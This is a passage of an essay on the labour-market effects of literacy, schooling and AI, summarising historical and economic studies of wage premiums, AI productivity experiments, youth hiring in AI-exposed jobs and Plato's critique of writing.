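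The evidence on what happened to ordinary copyists is poor. No register lists them before and after the 1470s, and most of the careers historians can trace are those of men who did well. Schöffer's name survives because he printed it in his books, but a copyist who ran out of commissions and took other work usually left no record. The historian Uwe Neddermeyer asked in the title of a 1997 article why scribes did not riot, as farm labourers did in 1830. Part of the reason could be that many copyists were monks or students who wrote part-time, so fewer people may have depended on the trade than the number of manuscripts suggests.

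### What literacy paid in Victorian England

By 1913 more than 99 percent of English bridegrooms could sign the marriage register, according to Vincent's *The Modern History of Literacy*. In *The Rise of Popular Literacy in Victorian England*, Mitch (2016, first published 1992) used job advertisements and more than 8,000 marriage certificates to find out what literacy was worth while it was still spreading. He estimated that only about 5 percent of men's jobs and 2 percent of women's jobs strictly required it in 1841. Many more workers had some use for it, and he judged that less than half of men in 1851 had jobs in which literacy was unlikely to help. Men who could sign were also more likely to rise to a better occupation than those who could not.

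Mitch's *Literacy and Mobility in Rural versus Urban Victorian England* compares Birmingham with rural Norfolk and finds that unskilled men in the city had quite high chances of moving up. Some evidence suggests that literacy made more difference in the countryside, perhaps because men there had fewer other ways to advance.

Long (2006), in *The Socioeconomic Return to Primary Schooling in Victorian England*, followed 5,337 boys from the 1851 census, which recorded whether they were at school, to the 1881 census, which recorded their occupations. Boys who were at school in 1851 went on to earn 7.7 percent more than similar boys who were not. For boys aged ten to thirteen, who had probably stayed at school longer, the difference was 10.7 percent. A father's position mattered far more. Being at school raised a boy's chance of reaching the second of five occupational classes by 2.8 percentage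 points, while having a father in that class raised it by 10.7 points.

School was still a good investment for an average family. Fees were about £0.34 a year, and the child gave up about £2.50 in wages. The gain of 7.7 percent of average earnings was worth £6.28 a year for the rest of a working life. In the fifth and lowest-paid class, and in the one above it, the gain was only £2.75 a year, and a family that badly needed money immediately might reasonably have sent the child to work.

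Long's estimates are probably too low. The census did not record wages, so he gave each man the typical pay of his occupation, which hides any extra pay a literate carpenter earned over an illiterate one. The census also recorded only who was at school in one spring, not how many years they attended. But illiterate men could do quite well elsewhere too. In Ontario, where more than 90 percent of adults could read, some of them held skilled jobs, according to Graff's *Literacy, Jobs, and Industrialization*.

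### American clerks and the high school

In the United States, office work paid well at the end of the nineteenth century because it usually required a high school diploma, and few people had one. *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (Goldin and Katz, 1995) found that ordinary office workers earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890, and about one and a half times as much by the late 1920s.

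Schools had multiplied in the meantime. Barely 10 percent of young Americans graduated from high school in 1910, but by the mid-1930s the typical young person did, according to Goldin's *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation of Education*. High school graduates made up 5.4 percent of the labour force in 1910 and 12.3 percent in 1930.

In the 1920s, the economist Paul Douglas gave three reasons for this: office machines were replacing skill, fewer immigrants were competing for manual jobs, and more educated people were looking for office work. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, tested all three and found that immigration mattered little. If immigrants had remained 22 percent of the workforce instead of falling to 16 percent, the supply of graduates relative to other workers would still have grown at 95 percent of its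 actual rate.

Pay in white-collar jobs that office machines had hardly touched fell almost as much, relative to manual pay, as clerks' pay did. Estimates for 1910 to 1930 show a relative fall of about 22 percent for associate professors and 13 percent for newly hired engineers, compared with about 20 percent for female clerks and 32 percent for male clerks. So a wider cause was at work, though machines may have added to the large loss for male clerks.

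In their earlier paper, Goldin and Katz treated machines as a secondary factor. Before adding machines, a firm needed an exceptionally quick and accurate person to keep its accounts. With an adding machine, an ordinary graduate could do the job, so the machine complemented ordinary graduates and substituted for exceptional clerks.

Many of the new clerks were women, who held about half of all clerical jobs by 1920. Goldin, in *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations*, found that women's clerical employment grew five times as fast as their manufacturing employment between 1890 and 1930, while female clerks' pay fell relative to that of women in factories. A woman who left a factory for an office in the 1920s could still be better off, even though office work paid less relative to factory work than it once had. The relative decline did not necessarily make established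 clerks poorer, because manual wages were rising quickly.

### Lower pay, greater value

Goldin and Katz explain the premium with a short formula, in which Δ means the change over the period:

Δ log(relative pay) = (Δ log(relative demand) − Δ log(relative supply)) ÷ σ

Here σ measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other. They use 1.64, which means that when graduates' relative pay falls by 1 percent, employers want about 1.64 percent more of them relative to other workers. From 1910 to 1930 the supply of graduates relative to other workers rose by 0.899 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Relative pay in white-collar work fell by 0.257, or 23 percent. Demand must therefore have risen by 0.478, or about 61 percent:

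(0.478 − 0.899) ÷ 1.64 = −0.257

The same formula gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the high schools had not expanded. Suppose a manual worker always earns 100, every graduate works in an office, and office pay starts at twice that in 1910, close to the ratio Goldin and Katz report.

| For every 100 workers | 1910 | 1930 | 1930 if graduates had stayed as scarce as in 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
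| High school graduates | 5.4 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| Pay of each graduate | 200 | 155 | 268 |
| Extra pay of each graduate | 100 | 55 | 168 |
| Extra pay of all graduates | 540 | 677 | 907 |

The premium each graduate earned fell by 45 percent between 1910 and 1930, but the total premium for all graduates rose. The total would have been even higher if graduates had stayed scarce, so it is a bad measure of what their skill was worth to the country.

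Output is a better measure. If wages reflect what people produce, someone who moves from a manual job to an office job raises output by the difference between the two wages. That difference would have been 168 for the first additional graduate and was 55 for the last. The 6.9 additional graduates therefore added between 380 (6.9 × 55) and 1,160 (6.9 × 168), or about 4 to 12 percent of what 100 manual workers earned, before subtracting the cost of the schools. The 5.4 who would have graduated anyway lost about 610 (5.4 × the 113 fall in the difference), which went to employers, customers and other workers.

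The last column depends on σ. If σ is 2, the value Goldin and Katz prefer for comparing high school graduates with dropouts before 1950, each scarce graduate would have earned an extra 142 instead of 168. Actual pay records show the same pattern as the example. In Iowa in 1915, men with a high school diploma earned about 45 percent more than men who had stopped after eighth grade. In 1940 they earned 32 percent more. Over the same years, high school graduates' share of all pay in the state rose from 9.1 to 23.9 percent.

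A skill that everyone has is the extreme case. Mitch (2010), in *Education and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, estimates how much schooling could add to income per worker:

income after ÷ income before = (1 + *r*)^(α · *S*)

*S* is the number of years of schooling added, *r* is how much each year raises a worker's output, and α is labour's share of national income, which he sets at 0.7. Giving everyone six more years of schooling, at 10 percent a year, would raise income per worker by about 49 percent, since 1.1^4.2 ≈ 1.49. None of that gain would appear as a premium for primary schooling, because every worker would have it.

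With a return of 5 percent a year, the same six years would add 23 percent. If the older boys in Long's study had three more years of school than the others, his result implies a return of about 3.6 percent a year, which would add only 16 percent over the six years. Mitch concludes that universal primary schooling explains at most about a fifth of the eightfold rise in world income per person between 1520 and 1992. The method also assumes that employers pay educated workers for what they produce. If employers partly used school records to pick out children from orderly families, some of the premium came from being chosen, and schooling everyone would add less than the formula implies.

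### If AI makes a skill common

If AI lets anyone draft a sound tenancy agreement, tenants and small landlords gain, including many who would never have paid a solicitor. Solicitors who made their living from such drafting lose their premium unless demand for agreements, or for checking them, grows enough to keep up with supply.

In American offices, demand for educated workers kept up with supply at first and then fell behind. Between 1890 and 1910 the relative supply of high school graduates grew by 37 percent, demand grew as fast, and their wage premium held steady. Over the next twenty years demand grew by 61 percent, but supply grew by 146 percent. Schools took two decades to produce that increase, whereas a company can offer a new AI skill to all its customers in a day. More work does not protect the premium either, since the number of clerks soared while their relative pay fell.

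The pay premium can also move to a scarcer skill. American college graduates' premium over high school graduates fell from 1915 to 1950, rose sharply after 1980, and by 2005 was back at its 1915 level. Goldin and Katz attribute most of the later rise to slower growth in the supply of college-educated workers while demand for them kept rising. If AI makes drafting common, the premium may go to people who can tell a good draft from a bad one, while such people are scarce.

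The comparison between literacy and AI is weakest on how people get the skill. Literacy usually came with years of schooling, which taught other things as well. Victorian schools taught arithmetic, and more than a third taught grammar and geography. Employers told parliamentary inquiries that schooled workers were easier to manage. Long treated matching reported ages in two censuses as a rough sign that a man could handle numbers, and found that this was more strongly linked to a better occupation than school attendance was. Part of what historians measure as the return to schooling was therefore a return to habits and knowledge that a chatbot does not supply when it drafts a letter.

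## What AI is doing to workers so far

American high schools reduced the extra pay clerks earned by teaching clerical skills to many more people. AI could narrow gaps between workers more directly, by giving weaker workers some of what stronger ones know. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to some workers and comparing them with similar workers without it. In some of these studies the weakest workers gained most, and in others the strongest did.

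### Beginners in a call centre and shopkeepers in Kenya

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with software by chat. Their employer introduced an AI tool in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The tool read each conversation and proposed replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore.

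Agents with the tool solved 15 percent more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the best became only a little faster and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The developers had trained the tool on past conversations, with particular attention to those of the best agents, so beginners who used it picked up the best agents' habits. The company did not pay the best agents for these conversations, and part of their bonus depended on outperforming the colleagues who were now catching up.

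In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment in which they randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser, built on GPT-4 and reached through WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. After five months the two groups had done equally well on average. But among owners whose businesses were already doing well, those with the adviser earned about 15 percent more than those with the guide. Among owners of weaker businesses, those with the adviser earned about 8 percent less.

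Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues concluded that the two groups differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The weaker owners tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more.

The call centre suited beginners because many customers had already reported the same faults, and an agent who passed on a bad answer often found out within minutes. A Kenyan shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices has no such record. The effect of a price cut takes weeks to appear and is hard to tell apart from the effect of a slow month.

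### Judging the answer

Results also depend on whether the model is good at the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues randomly gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 small tasks about launching a shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of them and worked 25 percent faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 40 percent higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by 43 percent, and those in the upper half by 17 percent.

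The researchers also gave the consultants a problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, because solving it required details from interview notes as well as a spreadsheet. Without AI, 84 percent of the consultants got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. Current models would very probably solve that problem, but consultants now give them harder ones, on which the models still make mistakes.

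People who cannot judge a model's answers end up performing about as well as the model. Beginners therefore improve a lot when the model is right, but can do worse than they would have alone when it is wrong. People who can judge the answers keep the good ones and discard the rest, so they gain less on easy tasks and lose less on hard ones. But checking takes time, and experts can overestimate how much time the model saves them.

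Even within programming, studies have found different effects from AI. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which an AI assistant suggested lines of code. Developers with the assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI on, and they took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

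That slowdown did not last. When METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time to finish tasks with AI, though the uncertainty range was from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

### When the AI does the whole task

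Each of those tools helped a person do a job. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, studied one that carried out a complete task. A recruitment company assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to be interviewed by a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever they preferred. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, and they were 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to still be there after a month. The experiment measured outcomes for applicants, not how many recruiters the company would need in the long run.

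Programmers have gone furthest in handing whole tasks to AI. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar examined companies that used Cursor, a code editor. After Cursor made its default setting an agent that writes and edits code, these companies added 39 percent more changes to their software than comparison companies did. More experienced programmers accepted the agent's code more often and were more likely to have it plan before writing code. Sarkar did not assign the agent at random, so companies that were about to produce more anyway may have been keener to use it. Experienced programmers had the advantage with the agent, whereas beginners had gained most from suggested lines of code.

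Knowing where to use AI is also a skill, at least for the people who run firms. In a 2026 experiment with 515 young, fast-growing companies, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning showed some founders how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those founders' companies found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned almost twice as much revenue as the rest, without seeking more staff.

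### The expert part and the routine part

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson propose a theory of how automation affects pay. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. Anyone who can do the expert tasks can also do the routine ones, but not the reverse. In their theory, pay depends on the scarcity of people who can do the hardest task left after automation.

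If a machine takes over an occupation's routine tasks, workers spend the whole day on expert ones. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and the occupation shrinks. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so the occupation grows and pay falls. For example, taxi drivers who had memorised a city's streets lost that advantage when satellite navigation let newcomers find their way.

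Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations over about four decades. They judged how expert a task was from the wording of its official description, on the principle that specialised work takes rarer words to describe. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost the data entry and sums but kept the problem-solving, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping, which was the most expert part of their job, and kept the handling of goods, so their pay fell and their numbers grew. The same pattern held across occupations generally.

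By this theory, the support agents were more like the inventory clerks, because the AI tool supplied skills that had taken six months to learn. The company could eventually hire less experienced people and pay them less. A lawyer who no longer drafts routine letters is more like the accounting clerk. The lawyer's pay may rise, but the firm needs fewer juniors, who used to learn the trade by drafting those letters.

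### An assistant or a worker

Autor and Thompson ask which tasks a machine removes. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs ask instead whether the machine can work without a person. In their model, people attempt problems and pass those they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. An AI that only assists can answer questions, while an autonomous AI can also take on problems by itself.

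A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a beginner can solve 60 of the 100 problems that arrive in a day, an expert can solve 95, and the AI can solve 80, including all 60 the beginner can. Answering a colleague's question takes half as long as attempting a problem, so one person or AI can answer 200 a day.

With an AI that only assists, the beginner passes 40 problems to the AI and ends the day with 80 solved. Computing is plentiful and this AI has no other use, so its help costs almost nothing. The expert gains nothing, because the AI knows less than the expert does.

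If the AI is autonomous, its owner can have it solve 80 problems a day on its own, so anyone who hires it must pay the value of 80 solved problems a day. Suppose an expert hires ten AI agents. They attempt 1,000 problems a day, solve 800 and pass the other 200 to the expert, which fills the expert's day. The expert solves 150 of those, bringing the team's total to 950. After paying the value of 800 for the agents, the expert keeps the value of 150.

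Beginners can still get help from an autonomous AI, but five of them must now share the cost of one. Together they solve 400 problems, pay 80 for the AI and keep 64 each.

| Problems solved a day, after paying for AI | Working alone | AI that only assists | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| Expert | 95 | 95 | 150 |

Ide and Talamàs conclude that AI that assists people benefits the least knowledgeable most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and leads to more total output. In the example, 950 problems are solved, and the owner of the ten agents receives the output from 800 of them, far more than the expert. The example also leaves out the teams people already work in, where an expert who earned income by answering beginners' questions could lose some of it to a cheap assistant.

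This theory fits the call centre and Cursor studies well but not the Kenyan one, where the AI only gave advice and yet the stronger owners gained. In the model, people always recognise a correct solution when they receive one, but the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have had trouble doing so.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Experiments of this kind follow people who already have a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied whether AI affects who gets one, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that were in the data for the whole period. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, using ratings that GPT-4 helped produce.

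Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

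The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Employers did not dismiss young workers in these jobs at a higher rate, and fewer of them left than before. Base pay hardly changed, although Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that it would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that losing expert tasks and losing routine tasks may have offsetting effects on pay, or that employers are slow to change salaries. Their data did not cover bonuses or share awards.

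The way people used AI also mattered. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in such use. It did not clearly fall in occupations where people mostly worked with the model, and employment of people aged 41 to 49 rose slightly faster there. This is roughly what Ide and Talamàs would predict.

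Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complement knowledge that comes from experience. They describe what happened without claiming that AI caused it, and three of their own checks support that caution.

Comparing only occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap falls to 6 points and could be due to chance. The smaller estimates are better if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, because education is then a rival explanation for the gap. But if AI does the work that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the AI effect that the economists wanted to measure.

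Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI gained 13 points on less exposed jobs by the middle of 2020, during the pandemic, and had lost that advantage by late 2022. It then fell about another 17 points, so the decline was more than a return to normal. Interest rates do not explain the fall either, because allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the result almost unchanged. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that finding with payroll data.

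The most serious weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs at ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell about 2 points behind, which was within the margin of error. ADP's sample has more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole, so perhaps large firms cut back first. The government data end in 2024, and the gap at ADP has widened since.

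### France, Canada and Denmark

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared permanent hiring in occupations with more and less exposure to AI in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and economic analysts.

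Permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often in the jobs most exposed to AI and 6 percent less often in the least exposed. Because fewer people left, employers had fewer jobs to fill, which explains how hiring could fall so far without a clear drop in total staff. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

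When few people leave their jobs, anybody looking for a first job struggles, with or without AI. This could hurt graduates in particular, because jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree and so hire more of their new workers after the age of 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this in the United States and found a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree.

Canada does not fit the pattern. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or pushed people out of work. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in those most vulnerable to being replaced by it.

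| Country and group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ages 22 to 25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, ages 21 to 29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada, ages 15 to 29 | Hiring rate, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian age group includes many teenagers and students working in shops and restaurants, where AI matters little, so a fall among new graduates could be hard to see. American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth also affected young Canadians in those years. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks some firms hired too many people during the pandemic. Mehdi does not doubt that AI is changing how people work,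 but said "it may not be eliminating entire jobs right now."

The most precise evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with government records of their pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. The first version ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent. Newer figures, cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), cover a longer period and rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after people began using AI.

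A null effect on average earnings is consistent with the fall in entry-level hiring elsewhere, because people who were never hired are not counted among workers who adopted chatbots on the job, and newcomers are a small part of any average. The Danish figures make it unlikely that chatbots had already changed established workers' pay much, but they mostly predate agents that do whole tasks.

Firms' expectations do not settle how AI will affect employment. Banque de France (2026) reports that manufacturers and service firms in the euro area that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster growth in staff, but the firms that use AI most may be the ones already doing well. Genre and Parpais found that firms in a survey of about 7,000 French companies expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

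### Jobs that appear late in the records

Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses in existing firms may show up in the statistics years before jobs in new ones. Both have an interest in the subject because they work for micro1, a company that supplies people to train and test AI models. Esposito also works for Northeastern University.

While computers were spreading, from 1982 to 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, and existing firms together lost about a million a year. Many new firms failed, but each year's new firms together still had about 80 percent of their original jobs after five years. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on company payrolls.

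In industries where more jobs were exposed to automation, older firms fell behind by the early 1980s, and these losses are well measured. New firms seem to have made up part of the loss later, but the evidence for this is weak because by 1998 the margins of error are larger than the estimates.

Esposito and Zhang explain the delay by comparing two uses of the same AI. A software company that already has customers can use it to answer support tickets, and needs fewer hours of work almost at once. A founder can use it to write a new product quickly, but still has to test it, find customers and perhaps obtain approvals before hiring anyone. Lower costs also don't immediately let existing firms sell more.

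They turn this into a mathematical model of the economy and ask what happens if computing for AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a project takes less effort. If the improvement arrives overnight, paid working hours fall 4.6 percent at once and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, recover after almost seven years, and are 0.32 percent above normal by the fifteenth year.

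That transition is mild compared with Engels' pause, but the model could hardly produce anything like that pause, because it treats everyone as a single household that owns the firms and the computers. If a 23-year-old misses out on work and a shareholder gains the same amount of income, nothing changes for that household. The long-run gain in hours also depends on how much people choose to work as they get richer. With a stronger preference for leisure, hours are still 0.5 percent below normal after fifteen years.

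Esposito and Zhang looked at American job records for 72 industries up to March 2026. Since late 2022, existing workplaces had lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, no faster than before, and new workplaces had added more jobs than that. Industries more exposed to language models lost about one percentage point more than average, but the margin of error was nearly twice that size.

This null result could mean that AI has had no effect on total employment, or that AI is spreading gradually, as in the seven-year version of the model, and the losses are too small to detect in payroll data. These two cases look the same in industry totals. Esposito and Zhang say the difference should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, which is where the American and French studies found it.

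Which reading is better depends partly on how fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies. The comparison starts each count at the first product people could use.

| Technology | Count starts | Use at work some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896, power line from Niagara Falls | About 10% of factory power after 8 years |
| Personal computers | 1977, first mass-market machines | 25% of workers after 7 years |
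| Internet | 1995, commercial opening | 42% of workers after 6 years |
| Generative AI | 2019, GPT-2 | 45% of workers after 7 years |

Counting from GPT-2, AI has spread about as fast as the internet. But hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, and counting from ChatGPT, generative AI reached 45 percent adoption in about three and a half years. The starting point matters because, in the model, an improvement that spreads over two years reduces paid hours by 1 to 2 percent if existing firms are slow to expand. That would have shown up as a stall in total employment, and no stall appeared. If AI's effect on costs has spread as fast as its use, the absence of a stall is stronger evidence under the faster count that the effect is small. But the effect on costs may well have spread more slowly, as the gains from factory motors did.

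Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite also found that people started 10 to 20 percent more businesses in industries where AI can do more of the work of founding one. The studies counted registrations and start-ups, few of which have many employees yet. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most such businesses are part-time, and nobody knows how many of them AI helped create.

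Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that automation has removed. A result above one means new activities have added more hours than were lost to automation. The hours added are hard to count if much of the new work is outside payrolls, and estimating the hours lost requires guessing how many people firms would have hired without AI. A rough version for 1990 to 2018 gives 1.09 or 2.92, depending on how one counts the losses.

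If new work takes one to three years to enter the records, they calculate, a true dip of 0.23 percent could look like one of 0.6 to 1 percent. One example of work outside payrolls is writing and grading material for AI models, which companies such as micro1 pay contractors to do. Esposito and Zhang estimate that this work amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs, in a country with more than 150 million people on payrolls.

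## What writing did to memory, and what AI does to learning

The experiments with call-centre agents and consultants measured what people could do while they had AI, but not what they could do after losing it. That question is much older than AI. The most famous objection to writing was that people who relied on it would keep less in their own memory.

### The king and the inventor of letters

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in about 370 BCE, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents his invention of letters to King Thamus. Theuth promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that they will do the opposite. "You have invented an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", he says in the translation on the Perseus website. *Phaedrus Part IV Pharmakon and Logos* (2014) explains that the Greek word translated as "elixir",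 *pharmakon*, could mean a medicine or a poison.

The king complains first that people who trust written marks will stop exercising their memories, which will weaken. A note, he says, can remind somebody of what they already know, but it can't teach them the subject. He also complains that pupils will read a great deal without a teacher and acquire "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". They will think they know things that they don't, and will be hard to get along with.

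Socrates adds his own complaint that a written text only repeats the same words when you ask what it means. It reaches people who understand it and people who don't, and it cannot defend itself when somebody misreads it. He prefers the "word which is written with intelligence in the mind of the learner", meaning knowledge that a person has worked through in conversation and can defend when challenged. He compares a serious teacher to a farmer who sows in good soil and waits eight months for the crop, and a writer to someone who forces plants to sprout in eight days for a festival. He still considers writing a decent pastime and a useful store of reminders for old age.

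Plato wrote these criticisms down, so he can hardly have thought books worthless. His two predictions need different evidence, because a weaker memory is the loss of a skill people already had, whereas people who mistake reading for understanding never acquire the understanding.

### Readers who memorised their books

Educated Europeans kept memorising texts after they took to books. Mary Carruthers showed in *The Book of Memory* (1990) that medieval scholars treated reading and memorising as parts of the same activity. They thought they had finished with a text only when they had memorised it in pieces they could find and recombine. Hugh of St Victor, who taught in Paris in the early twelfth century, told his pupils to picture a numbered row of places and put the opening words of one psalm in each. A pupil could then go straight to any psalm, or recite them in reverse order. Hugh also told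 pupils always to study from the same copy, because the colour of the letters and their position on the page helped them remember the words.

Medieval scholars trained their memories partly because few of them owned many books, and a preacher or a lawyer away from his library had only what he remembered. They also believed that a good memory made a person wiser and more virtuous, since it supplied examples for judging new cases. Memory training continued after the arrival of print. Peter of Ravenna, a law teacher, published a popular handbook on it in 1491.

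Carruthers's evidence comes from the most learned people of the time and from manuals on what students ought to do, so we can infer little from it about ordinary clerks. But it shows that writing allows people to neglect their memories without forcing them to.

Ordinary people in England were slow to rely on documents. Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (1979) traces the change from the Norman Conquest to 1307. At the start of that period, people who gave land to a church proved the gift with witnesses and an object. Durham Cathedral kept a broken knife that marked one such gift. In the early 1100s, a letter from the Pope contradicted what three bishops swore he had told them, and the king's supporters argued that the bishops' word should count for more than sheepskins blackened with ink.

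People had some reason to be suspicious of documents, because many were undated and monks had forged a good number of charters. They came to trust documents as clerks added dates and seals and kept copies that others could check. The royal writing office used about three and a half pounds of sealing wax a week in the late 1220s and about thirty-two by the late 1260s. Even so, people commonly had documents read aloud to them, and courts still asked neighbours to remember when somebody was born.

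### The claim that literacy changed thinking

Some twentieth-century scholars believed that writing had given people a new way of thinking. In "The Consequences of Literacy" (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that societies without writing adjust the past to fit the present, and that nobody notices because they have no record of the earlier version. Around 1900, British officials in what is now Ghana recorded that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, each of whom ruled a division. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the Gonja said the founder had five sons. Goody and Watt thought that Greeks who could compare two written accounts began to doubt both, and that history and formal logic developed from such comparisons.

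Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar, went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), claiming that writing had restructured human consciousness. He relied heavily on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there were. One man who could not read replied that he had seen a black bear and no others. Villagers with some education usually answered that the bears were white.

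The villagers Luria interviewed who could read had learned in classes, where teachers ask questions they already know the answers to, and many had also worked on new collective farms. The interviews therefore cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of schooling.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom could read and write without having gone to school. The Vai have had their own script since about the 1830s, in which each character stands for a syllable. Men learned it at home from a friend or relative, often within a couple of months, and used it for letters and accounts. Some Vai also learned Arabic by memorising the Qur'an, and some learned English in government schools. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had one kind of literacy, several or none.

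In the study reported in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), several hundred adults took tests of memory, sorting and reasoning, including logic puzzles like Luria's. Knowing the Vai script did not make people better at abstract reasoning in general. People who had been to an English school were better at explaining their answers, something teachers demand.

The scripts did bring narrower skills, which matched the ways people used them. Readers of Vai were good at explaining a board game to somebody who could not see the board, much as a letter writer must explain things to a reader far away. They were also better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time. People who had studied the Qur'an did especially well at recalling a list that grew by one word each turn, which is close to how they had learned to recite.

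This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read transforms an individual's mind, but weaker evidence about whole societies. The Vai had few books in their script and no libraries, so they had little chance to do what Goody and Watt imagined, comparing written accounts over centuries. Such comparison may change what a society knows even if no single reader thinks differently.

### What people forget when a computer remembers

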